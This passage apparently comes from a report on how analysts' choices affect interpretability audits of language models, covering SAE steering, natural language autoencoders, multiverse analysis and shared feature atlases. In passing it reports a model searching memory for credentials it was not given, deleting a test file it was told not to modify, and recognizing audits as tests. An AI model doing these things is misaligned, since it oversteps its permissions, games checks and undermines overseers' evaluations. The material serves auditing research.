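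The candidates came from a large panel that included SAE features. The three groups with reliable effects all consisted of directions for emotions and personality traits, which Anthropic derives from contrasting texts instead of from an SAE. Amplifying directions for calm emotions made destructive actions more common, while amplifying frustration or caution made them less common. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the panel, so it is hard to judge how many reliable-looking effects chance could have produced. But Anthropic also found that in sessions without steering, calm emotions were more active before destructive actions and frustration and caution were less active, which makes a chance result less likely.

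Steering a feature in only one direction can also give misleading results. When Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given, a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Inhibiting the feature reduced the searching because the model used ordinary means instead. Moderately amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. An auditor who tested only inhibition would conclude that the feature encourages the searching, and testing only amplification would lead to the opposite conclusion.

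In some other cases, moderate amplification made misbehavior more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its badness. Auditors therefore also have to report the direction and strength of steering, and a change in behavior confirms a label only if it matches the change expected from that label.

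### Too many activations to read

SAE features remain awkward to use even with filters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a collection of early results that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting, gives two reasons. One is the number of activations, which reaches 2,000 for a 20-token exchange and 2 million for a 20,000-token transcript if 100 features are active on each token. The other is that many features are "boring", meaning that they concern syntax or the particular words in which a model expresses a decision, and have no bearing on safety. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, but it reports varying success with such workarounds.

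The update proposes turn-averaged SAEs. Instead of analyzing each token, researchers average the activation vectors of all T tokens in one speaker's turn,

x̄ = (1/T) Σ x_t

and train an SAE to reconstruct the average. If 100 features are active per reconstruction, a turn of 1,000 tokens then has 100 activations to read instead of 100,000.

The researchers tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

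The new turn-averaged features did worse than ordinary features on one test and better on another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each set of features to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% with turn-averaged ones, probably because ordinary features often identify exact phrases. When it judged which set described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time.

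Averaging over a turn makes brief signals hard to see, so an auditor who expects deception to show up in one sentence of a long reply may still need the ordinary SAE. A turn-averaged SAE also has a new dictionary of features to label.

### Describing an activation without a dictionary

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method that doesn't use features at all. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs z about it. The activation reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h. The team trains both to reduce

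L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. Text that leaves out important information gives a poor reconstruction, so training favors informative text. In the autoencoders that the team evaluated, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This removes several of the choices in a feature audit, such as which passages to select for each feature, how to score labels, and how to rank thousands of features. But most of those choices have a counterpart here.

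| With a dictionary | With a natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Which SAE to use | Which layer to read and which trained autoencoder to use |
| Which explainer and prompt wrote the labels | Which texts taught the verbalizer to write |
| Which passages ended up in the draw | Which text the verbalizer happens to sample |
| Which features to inspect | Which tokens to read |
| What activation threshold to set | What counts as a mention of the concept |

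The verbalizer's writing style comes partly from Claude Opus 4.5. Untrained copies of the verbalizer produced nonsense, so the team first trained them on text summaries by that model, and the style of these summaries persisted through the rest of training.

The choice of tokens can change what an audit finds, and auditors can't read the verbalizer's output for all of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. In one episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify such files, and the verbalizer's text referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens. An auditor who read the text for one random token would probably have missed these references.

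The verbalizer also samples its words, so it can describe the same activation differently each time. Suppose 20% of its descriptions of one activation mention a test. An auditor who samples one description has a 20% chance of seeing a mention, while an auditor who samples five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). If both count any mention as a sign that the model recognized a test, they can report very different recognition rates for the same model.

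The text can also be false, which is a more serious problem. For a prompt about a man and a carrot, the verbalizer's output included the false claim that the context contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the general theme. For example, the text may name a particular king when the passage mentions only his dynasty. Claims that recur on several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so the team looks for repeated themes and gives little weight to single details. This helps filter out random inventions, but neighboring tokens share much of their context, so they could also share an error.

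An auditor can read the transcript to check a claim about the context, but not to check a claim that the model suspects a test. The team therefore tested whether the measured rate of suspicion changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than on real conversations, and it fell when they rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the method detects something related to tests, but it doesn't establish how accurate any one rate is.

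### Counting signs that a model recognizes a test

Anthropic used the verbalizer to measure how often Mythos Preview recognized that it was in a simulated audit. The company first removed transcripts that openly mentioned testing. It then applied the verbalizer to one token per turn, the colon that marks the start of the model's reply, because the model often stores information about the reply at that token. A language model graded the resulting text.

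| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Turns with clear signs of evaluation awareness | 7.6% |
| Turns with clear or ambiguous signs | 17.0% |
| Separate conversations with signs that the model didn't express in words | 28.7% |
| Whole investigations with internal signs | More than half |

All four figures come from the same set of audits. A longer unit is more likely to contain at least one sign, just as a single active token can flag a whole transcript. Anthropic adds that some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed the test openly, which probably raised the last figure. As a control, it examined about 2,700 turns from its employees' coding sessions and found signs in seven, or 0.3%. The model's internal state therefore probably differs between audits and ordinary work, but how large the problem appears depends on the unit counted.

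Anthropic also tried a probe, a single direction computed from prompts that did or didn't describe a situation as a test. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic published four examples that the verbalizer had flagged and that scored in the probe's top 5%. Agreement makes these examples more credible, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer's 7.6% figure is accurate, because two unrelated methods would also flag some of the same turns. If the probe flagged 5% of turns and the verbalizer 7.6%, they would both flag about 38 turns in 10,000 by chance.

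The two main methods gave different results for the deleted test file. The verbalizer's text often mentioned a grader, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for one. The company trusted the verbalizer because the theme recurred on so many tokens, and it suggested that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. This is plausible, but the verbalizer may partly have been repeating the task's instructions, which said that most of the model's reward would come from making failing tests pass. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader affected what the model did.

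### Finding leads and setting requirements

Anthropic's researchers know that their tools are noisy, but they argue that the tools are still worth using because a lead only has to be good enough to justify a closer look. They read the verbalizer's text for themes and try to corroborate a finding with independent methods before fully trusting it.

The best example comes from the Opus 4.6 audit. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Once they found the data, the verbalizer's text no longer had to be right in every detail.

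Noisy leads are still useful if the auditor has a good way to check them, and an unstable label then mostly wastes her time. Suppose that only 20 of 100 leads are real, and that a follow-up test confirms 90% of the real leads and 5% of the false ones. She would report 18 real findings and 4 false ones, so about 82% of what she reports would be true.

However, the check has to be independent. If one language model labels a feature, a related model flags concerning transcripts, and a third evaluates the steering results, the same mistake about what the feature means may affect all three steps. Searching the training data, as in the Opus 4.6 case, avoids this problem.

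Follow-up tests also can't help when the auditor never finds a lead. In a test by Anthropic, an automated auditor tried to discover the hidden motivation behind a model's many odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Because the auditor failed in at least 85% of attempts even with the autoencoder, finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model had no hidden motivation.

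A pass-or-fail requirement needs much more stable measurements, because the result leads to a decision and there may be no further investigation after a pass. Suppose a regulator allowed a release only if a model showed evaluation awareness in fewer than 10% of its turns during an audit. Mythos Preview would pass with 7.6% if Anthropic counted only clear signs, and fail with 17.0% if it included ambiguous ones. It would also fail if the regulator counted conversations instead of turns. A developer could defend any of these rules, but one that wanted to release its model would have a reason to prefer counting only turns with clear signs.

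## Ways to test and limit the effect of analysts' choices

A regulator who needs stable audit results can measure how much a finding depends on the analyst's choices, or require all analysts to make the same choices. Psychologists developed methods for both, and interpretability researchers have recently begun to use them. Most of these methods help analysts agree with each other, which is easier than helping them reach correct conclusions.

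### Running every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the defensible analyses of the same data and count how many lead to each conclusion. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016) and tried it on a published study of 275 women. The original researchers had reported that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women with partners (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues listed five choices behind this result, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, and took the alternatives from earlier papers where they could. Of the 120 consistent combinations, 7 gave a significant result, compared with the 6 expected if there were no real effect.

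The results were less clear in a second study of 502 women, where 88 of 210 combinations were significant. Much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which analysts could count as single or as committed. A clearer question would have removed that choice and left 70 combinations. Steegen and colleagues call this "deflating the multiverse" and consider it the right response when results depend heavily on one choice.

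Analysts' choices can also change results in other fields. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalyzed one study in 3,072 ways. Only six of these analyses reproduced all four original results, and in about a third, at least one result pointed in the opposite direction.

### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale (2026) applied the method to interpretability in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of circuits rather than dictionary features. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that is thought to carry out one behavior. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such connections, completes sentences like "Anna and Ben had lunch, and Ben gave the bill to" with the right name. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent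 analysts would file the same account.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to find important connections | 7, of which 1 failed to run |
| Way of disabling a connection | 7 |
| Altered text used for comparison | 4, needed by 5 of the 7 ways of disabling |
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed that selects the prompts | 5 |

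The ways of disabling and the altered texts form 22 combinations (5 × 4 + 2), so the grid has 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. Every option came from a published implementation. Fixed code, not a language model, then turned each circuit into a claim about whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how large it is.

Only 7,561 specifications produced a claim. If n_c of the N specifications lead to claim c, the share of pairs that disagree is

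F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

| Pairs compared | Share that disagree |
|---|---|
| All specifications with a claim | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| All, but the claim names only the layers | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size, and the claim names only the layers | 27.1% |

There were nine different claims, so F could not have exceeded about 89%. The most common, from 41.1% of specifications, was a large circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was a small circuit in the late layers. An official who received both claims would have contradictory accounts of the same model.

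Random sets of connections matched for size disagree 38.2% of the time, so the 27.1% disagreement rate shows that the circuits contain some real information. But a regulator can't reduce disagreement to 27.1% by prescribing a size, since size is partly a result of the analysis. The very largest circuits also lower the rate, because they all lead to the same claim. Among circuits of 2,000 connections or fewer, between 34% and 58% of same-size pairs disagree when the claim includes the size class.

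One objection is that different circuits may be equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, only slightly more than expected by chance given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement).

In the study, the method of disabling connections, combined with the altered text, accounted for 79% of the variance in circuit size, while the metric accounted for less than 1%. Yet holding the metric constant did the most to make claims agree. Similarly, in a feature audit, the choice that most affects autointerpretability scores may not be the one that changes the auditor's finding.

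The percentages don't carry over to feature audits. They come from one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia 160M. The threshold rule also discarded specifications very unevenly. It found no acceptable circuit for 0.3% of those using the comprehensiveness metric, but for 63% to 78% of those using each of the other three. As a result, 52% of the claims use comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25%. The metric has even more influence on the 59.4% figure, which weights every pair equally, because about 77% of the same-metric pairs use it.

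Multiverse analyses that rely on automated tools often lose data unevenly. In *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), one of the language models used to classify political texts failed on more than half of them. Failures were more common for some parties than for others, which distorted the comparison between left and right. In a feature audit, the equivalent losses are features with too few passages and features for which the explainer finds no concept. An auditor should count these separately for each option.

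### A multiverse for a feature audit

Nobody in the studies described so far has run a full multiverse from example passages to an audit finding, but a modest one would be feasible. Suppose that an auditor asks whether a model represents being tested, and chooses these options:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Three capable language models | 3 |
| Prompt | General instructions, or a focus on the marked tokens | 2 |
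| Example passages | Strongest, random, quantiles | 3 |
| Ranking of features | Difference in means, Cohen's d | 2 |
| Reporting threshold | Above zero, a quarter of the maximum, half the maximum | 3 |
| Filter | None, or a minimum label score | 2 |

This makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 216 specifications. She also needs a rule that turns each one into a yes-or-no claim. For example, the claim is "yes" if the top 20 features include one that has a label mentioning tests or evaluation and exceeds the threshold in at least 10% of the transcripts.

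The labels depend only on the first three choices, so she needs 18 sets of labels. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, that is about 1.2 million labels, or roughly $240 at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated. Scoring the labels for the filter would cost more, but she could score only those for features near the top of a ranking.

Mahale proposes that a claim should count as fit for filing only if a set share of specifications give the same answer, and tests shares of 80%, 90% and 95%. The 80% threshold, which requires at least 173 of the 216 specifications, is fairly weak. If 173 specifications lead to "yes" and 43 to "no", two auditors who each pick one at random will still disagree 32% of the time. At 95%, or 206 specifications, they would disagree 9% of the time.

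Suppose that the auditor gets 150 "yes" and 66 "no", which fails the rule. The breakdown by threshold could be more useful than the total:

| Reporting threshold | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 72 | 0 |
| A quarter of the maximum | 70 | 2 |
| Half the maximum | 8 | 64 |

The explainer, prompt and passages hardly matter here. She could report that weak activity is widespread and strong activity is rare, and both statements would hold in most of the relevant specifications. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) offers a general method for measuring how much each decision matters. It also flags decisions that have little effect on average but change the result in a few combinations, which a simple table can miss.

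The three thresholds in the table may not belong in one multiverse. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that analysts should combine specifications only if they address the same question about equally well. "Is there any sign of test recognition?" and "Is there a strong sign?" are different questions. Options can also differ in quality. If five choices have two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only 1 of the 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option throughout, and the other 31 can obscure its result.

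The agreement share therefore depends on who draws up the list of specifications. Suppose that 173 of the 216 specifications support the claim, and the developer asks for a fourth explainer, a tiny model that writes vague labels. If none of its 72 specifications support the claim, agreement drops from 80% to 60%, although nobody has learned anything about the audited model, so the share should not be read as the probability that the claim is true. Researchers have started to build multiverses with AI, which makes long lists easy to produce, but *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that there is no "correct" multiverse.

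When nobody knows whether the options for a decision are equivalent, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating a multiverse analysis as exploratory. Many choices in feature audits are probably of this kind. Small explainers are clearly worse, but no one has established whether random passages or quantiles work better for finding a feature about tests.

### Averaging over draws

Chance differences between draws don't call for a multiverse, because an auditor can average them away. Evans (2021), in *Spearman-Brown formula*, plots how the reliability of a test grows with its number of items:

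R_n = nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the reliability of one item, and R_n is the reliability of the average over n items. An item here is one draw, and ρ is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Averaging divides the noise variance by n and leaves the lasting differences between features unchanged. The table applies the formula to detection scores, using the ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues measured across draws.

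| Draws averaged | Pythia (ICC 0.178) | Apertus (ICC 0.071) | A score with ICC 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |

On Pythia, it takes about 14 draws to reach 0.75, the value the team calls good. The confidence interval for the ICC runs from 0.126 to 0.232, so the number needed could be anywhere from 10 to 21. If the ICC is zero, no number of draws is enough, because there are no lasting differences to find by averaging.

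The team's estimates for simulation and purity were at or below zero, but they included shifts that moved all the features' scores together. Such shifts don't affect the ranking if all features go through the same draws. Reaching 0.75 for simulation would take 22 draws on Pythia, where the rough corrected value is 0.12, and 72 on Apertus, where it is 0.04. All these numbers hold only if the noise is independent across draws, and a shared random seed could easily make it dependent.

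Averaging scores over several draws is affordable for a short list of features. Scoring 250 features on 14 draws would cost about $21 at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama 70B. However, the explainer in this experiment wrote a new label for each draw, so the average measures how well the procedure labels a feature. To grade one published label, an auditor should keep its wording fixed and redraw only the scoring passages.

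Single draws don't belong in a multiverse beside averages, because an average over 14 draws is more reliable than one draw. Del Giudice and Gangestad give a similar example. A 25-item questionnaire on well-being had a reliability of about 0.80, which implies only 0.14 for a single item. A team that studied teenagers' use of technology nevertheless built a multiverse that included more than 15,000 measures made from parts of such questionnaires.

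Drawing more samples can't correct a test that is wrong in the same way every time. In the invented example of a feature for "shall", the label "legal text" scored 0.97 against random web passages, and averaging over a thousand draws of such passages would give about the same score.

### Stability checks and reporting rules

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for teams to run before they interpret their scores. The team varies one factor, by default the draw, over several runs. The scores pass if their intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features have a lift of at least 2. None of the four scoring methods would pass when the draw varies, since the highest ICC on either model was 0.35. Detection would pass if only the explainer varied.

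The check takes little effort and would have exposed the instability that average scores hide. But the requirement for lists is too weak, since one shared feature out of ten can be enough to pass. An ICC of 0.5 also means half of the variance is still noise. The check varies only one factor at a time, so a pass for draws does not test the effect of the explainer or of combinations of choices.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, suggest a much stricter standard for circuits, based on bootstrapping. A researcher draws a new data set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all. She repeats the whole analysis on at least 100 such data sets and reports the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. The team tentatively proposes a minimum of 0.8 for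 calling a circuit stable. Two top-ten feature lists would need at least nine features in common to reach that.

In the team's experiments with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the average was 0.56 with bootstrapped data, 0.79 with fresh data from the same source, and 0.80 with reworded prompts. Bootstrapped data sets probably do worse partly because they contain only about 63% of the original examples. Even the exact effect of disabling one connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean, so some of the instability comes from the model rather than the method.

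The bootstrap works just as well for a feature audit. The auditor resamples her test prompts and ordinary prompts, ranks the features again, and counts how often feature 902 stays in the top 20. A count such as 94 of 100 resamples is more informative than a rank. But the bootstrap can't measure the effect of choices that she holds fixed. On one task, the circuit from one combination of settings had a Jaccard index of only 0.09 with the typical circuit across settings. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability, which more prompts can reduce, from non-identifiability, in which several explanations fit equally well however much data there is.

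A checklist lets other people find out why results differ, though it can't make the results more stable. Van der Ben and colleagues ask for five items, but they designed their list for papers that compare SAEs, so an audit needs a longer one.

| Item | What the checklist asks for | What an audit should add |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter | The audited texts and the comparison texts |
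| Sampling | Number of passages and how the team chose them | Where the negatives came from |
| Draws | Number of independent draws | Whether the draws shared a random seed |
| Explainer | Name and version | Its prompt, and the scorer with its prompt |
| Stability | ICC or top-k lift | Whether the finding itself changed |
| Selection and counting | Nothing | Ranking rule, number of features inspected, activation threshold, unit of counting |

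Even the short list would have helped readers of the two published audits, because neither audit identified the explainer or provided the passages on which the labels were based. The list's most serious omission is the scorer.

### Deciding in advance

Preregistration, or publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results, stops an analyst from trying several thresholds and reporting the most convenient one. A preregistered audit still covers only one of the 216 specifications. Preregistration also doesn't make the chosen threshold less arbitrary, so Steegen and colleagues reject it as a way to reduce the number of specifications in a multiverse.

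The two methods work well together. Mahale preregistered the whole grid, the code that writes the claims, and the criteria for success, and drafted an abstract in advance for each of the two possible outcomes. A log recorded every departure from the plan and whether the decision came before or after the relevant result. However, one preregistered comparison seemed to show that claims differ more than the underlying mechanisms do, even though the difference met the criterion at only 4 of 10 circuit sizes. Mahale reported both results, which is better than hiding the planned analysis or reporting it alone.

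Because an auditor can't preregister a claim about a particular feature before she discovers it, she can preregister the search first and then separately preregister a confirmation test on held-out prompts. The confirmation requires much less evidence because it tests only one feature, chosen beforehand. If that feature perfectly separates ten test prompts from ten ordinary ones, the result is very strong evidence, even though it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the whole dictionary.

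Held-out prompts offer less protection if they come from the same source as the prompts used in the search. If every test prompt contains a list of answer options, a feature that responds to such lists will pass the held-out check as easily as the search. The new prompts should include tests without the suspected cue and ordinary requests with it.

### Evaluating features without labels

Another way to limit the effect of a choice is to remove the step that requires it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose test whether a feature has a recognizable pattern without asking anyone to describe it. In their main task, intruder detection, a person or language model receives five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that does not. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

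People found the intruder 64% of the time on average across 105 features of a small model. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, which suggests a strong language model can do this task. Llama 8B did much worse, with an average accuracy of 27% and a correlation of 0.52.

The results of this method don't depend on the explainer, its prompt or the wording of the label, but they do depend on the evaluator, as the results with Llama 8B show, and on the passages. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher with the strongest tenth of activations than with the weakest. Scores also vary by chance, and in a test with 50 questions, the measured accuracy of a feature with a true accuracy of 64% will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. The software marks random tokens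 in the intruder, so an auditor should check whether the marks alone reveal the answer, as Chen found in some fuzzing data.

Paulo and Belrose also propose a version that takes less compute because it uses a small embedding model instead of a large language model. The embedding model turns passages into vectors, and the score reflects whether passages that activate the feature lie closer to each other than to other passages. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human intruder scores when the embedding model was trained for the task, and 0.42 when it wasn't. The training examples came from features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so label-based scores still influenced the result indirectly.

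These tests are mainly useful to auditors for discarding features that have no pattern before an explainer produces a false label for them. They can't replace labels, because even a 100% score on intruder detection doesn't show whether a feature concerns safety tests or school exams.

### What a fixed protocol settles

A regulator could instead prescribe the dictionary, passages, explainer, prompt, ranking rule and threshold. Prescribing only some of these may leave a lot of disagreement, as Mahale's 59.4% with a fixed metric suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a unified framework for evaluating interpretability claims. A shared standard of this kind would at least make audits of different models comparable.

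But when a protocol fixes every choice, agreement between auditors is no longer evidence that they are right. If the protocol requires auditors to label each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, every auditor labels the invented deception feature "bluffing in poker", misses it in a search for "deception", and wrongly concludes that the model has no such feature.

If 30% of the defensible procedures would miss this feature and ten auditors choose procedures independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If a committee picks one procedure at random for everybody, the chance is 30%. Each auditor has a 30% chance of missing the feature either way, but when they all use the same procedure, there is no disagreement to alert anyone to the mistake.

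When a protocol is public, developers also know what to optimize. Mahale's study uses four metrics, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and Mahale cites earlier work in which researchers inflated these two without changing a model's predictions or explanations.

If a protocol names a commercial explainer, nobody can reproduce the labels if the company updates or withdraws the model. An open model such as Llama 3.1 70B is safer because a regulator can keep a copy, and in tests by Paulo and colleagues its labels scored about as well as Claude's. Another solution is to write the labels once, publish them and reuse them.

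### Reference feature atlases

Labels for one model's dictionary normally become useless when the next model appears. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to avoid this with a dictionary that several models share. They trained it jointly on four open models, with 65,536 features, so that the labels need to be written only once. To attach a new model, they fit a single matrix D that predicts the new model's activations from the shared features:

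ĥ = D z

The feature values z come from running the four reference models on the text, not from the audited model. An active exam feature on a transcript therefore shows only how the reference models represent that transcript. Wu and Che count an active feature as evidence about the audited model only if they have further support, such as a large entry for the feature in D or a change in behavior when they steer it.

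The shared features left 59% of the variance in activations unexplained when Mistral 7B was the new model, and 73% when Qwen 2.5 7B was. Wu and Che train a second SAE on this remainder, h − ĥ, to find what is unusual about the new model. The second SAE's features have no existing labels, so analysts must again choose passages, an explainer and a prompt for what may be the most important part of the audit.

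To test the method, researchers trained Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or recommend the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features of the remainder by the difference between relevant and control prompts, and a feature for the planted behavior came first in all six runs. Suppressing the six top-ranked directions eliminated the behavior, though it could also make the answers generic. On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary shared by two models. An auditor who inspected only the top five features would therefore find the behavior only with the atlas, while one who inspected the top 20 would find it with any of the three.

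The atlas also requires analysts to choose a panel of reference models. With Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo as the panel, Qwen's remainder contained a group of features about emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. Suppressing them reduced the share of law-and-order framing on a set of political prompts from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che acknowledge that these features might not have stood out if the panel had included models more closely related to Qwen. A mechanism that all the reference models share never appears in the remainder, so a shared habit such as flattering users could pass as normal.

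### Correcting a shared mistake

Defenders of standard protocols can reply that people can at least study a shared mistake. If 50 audits used the same atlas and someone shows that its label for feature 902 is wrong, she can find and correct every audit that relied on that label. If each auditor had written their own labels, she would have to check 50 of them, and many auditors might not have kept theirs.

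Researchers can also measure the error rate of a fixed protocol by running it on models with known hidden behaviors, such as the 56 in AuditBench. If the protocol finds the behavior in 28 of them, its success rate is 50%, with a margin of at least 13 percentage points in either direction. A regulator could then treat a clean result as weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior. A procedure that an analyst improvised for a single audit has no comparable figure. The measured rate is only a guide, because planted behaviors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

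A mistake in a fixed protocol will be found only if someone looks for it, and fixing the protocol removes the most obvious reason to look. A regulator could compensate by having a second team repeat a random sample of audits, say one in ten, with different passages, explainers and thresholds. If the protocol gives the wrong answer in 30% of audits and the second team notices half of those errors, it will find about three in 20 repeated audits. The routine audits would remain comparable, and the regulator would learn which parts of the protocol to change.
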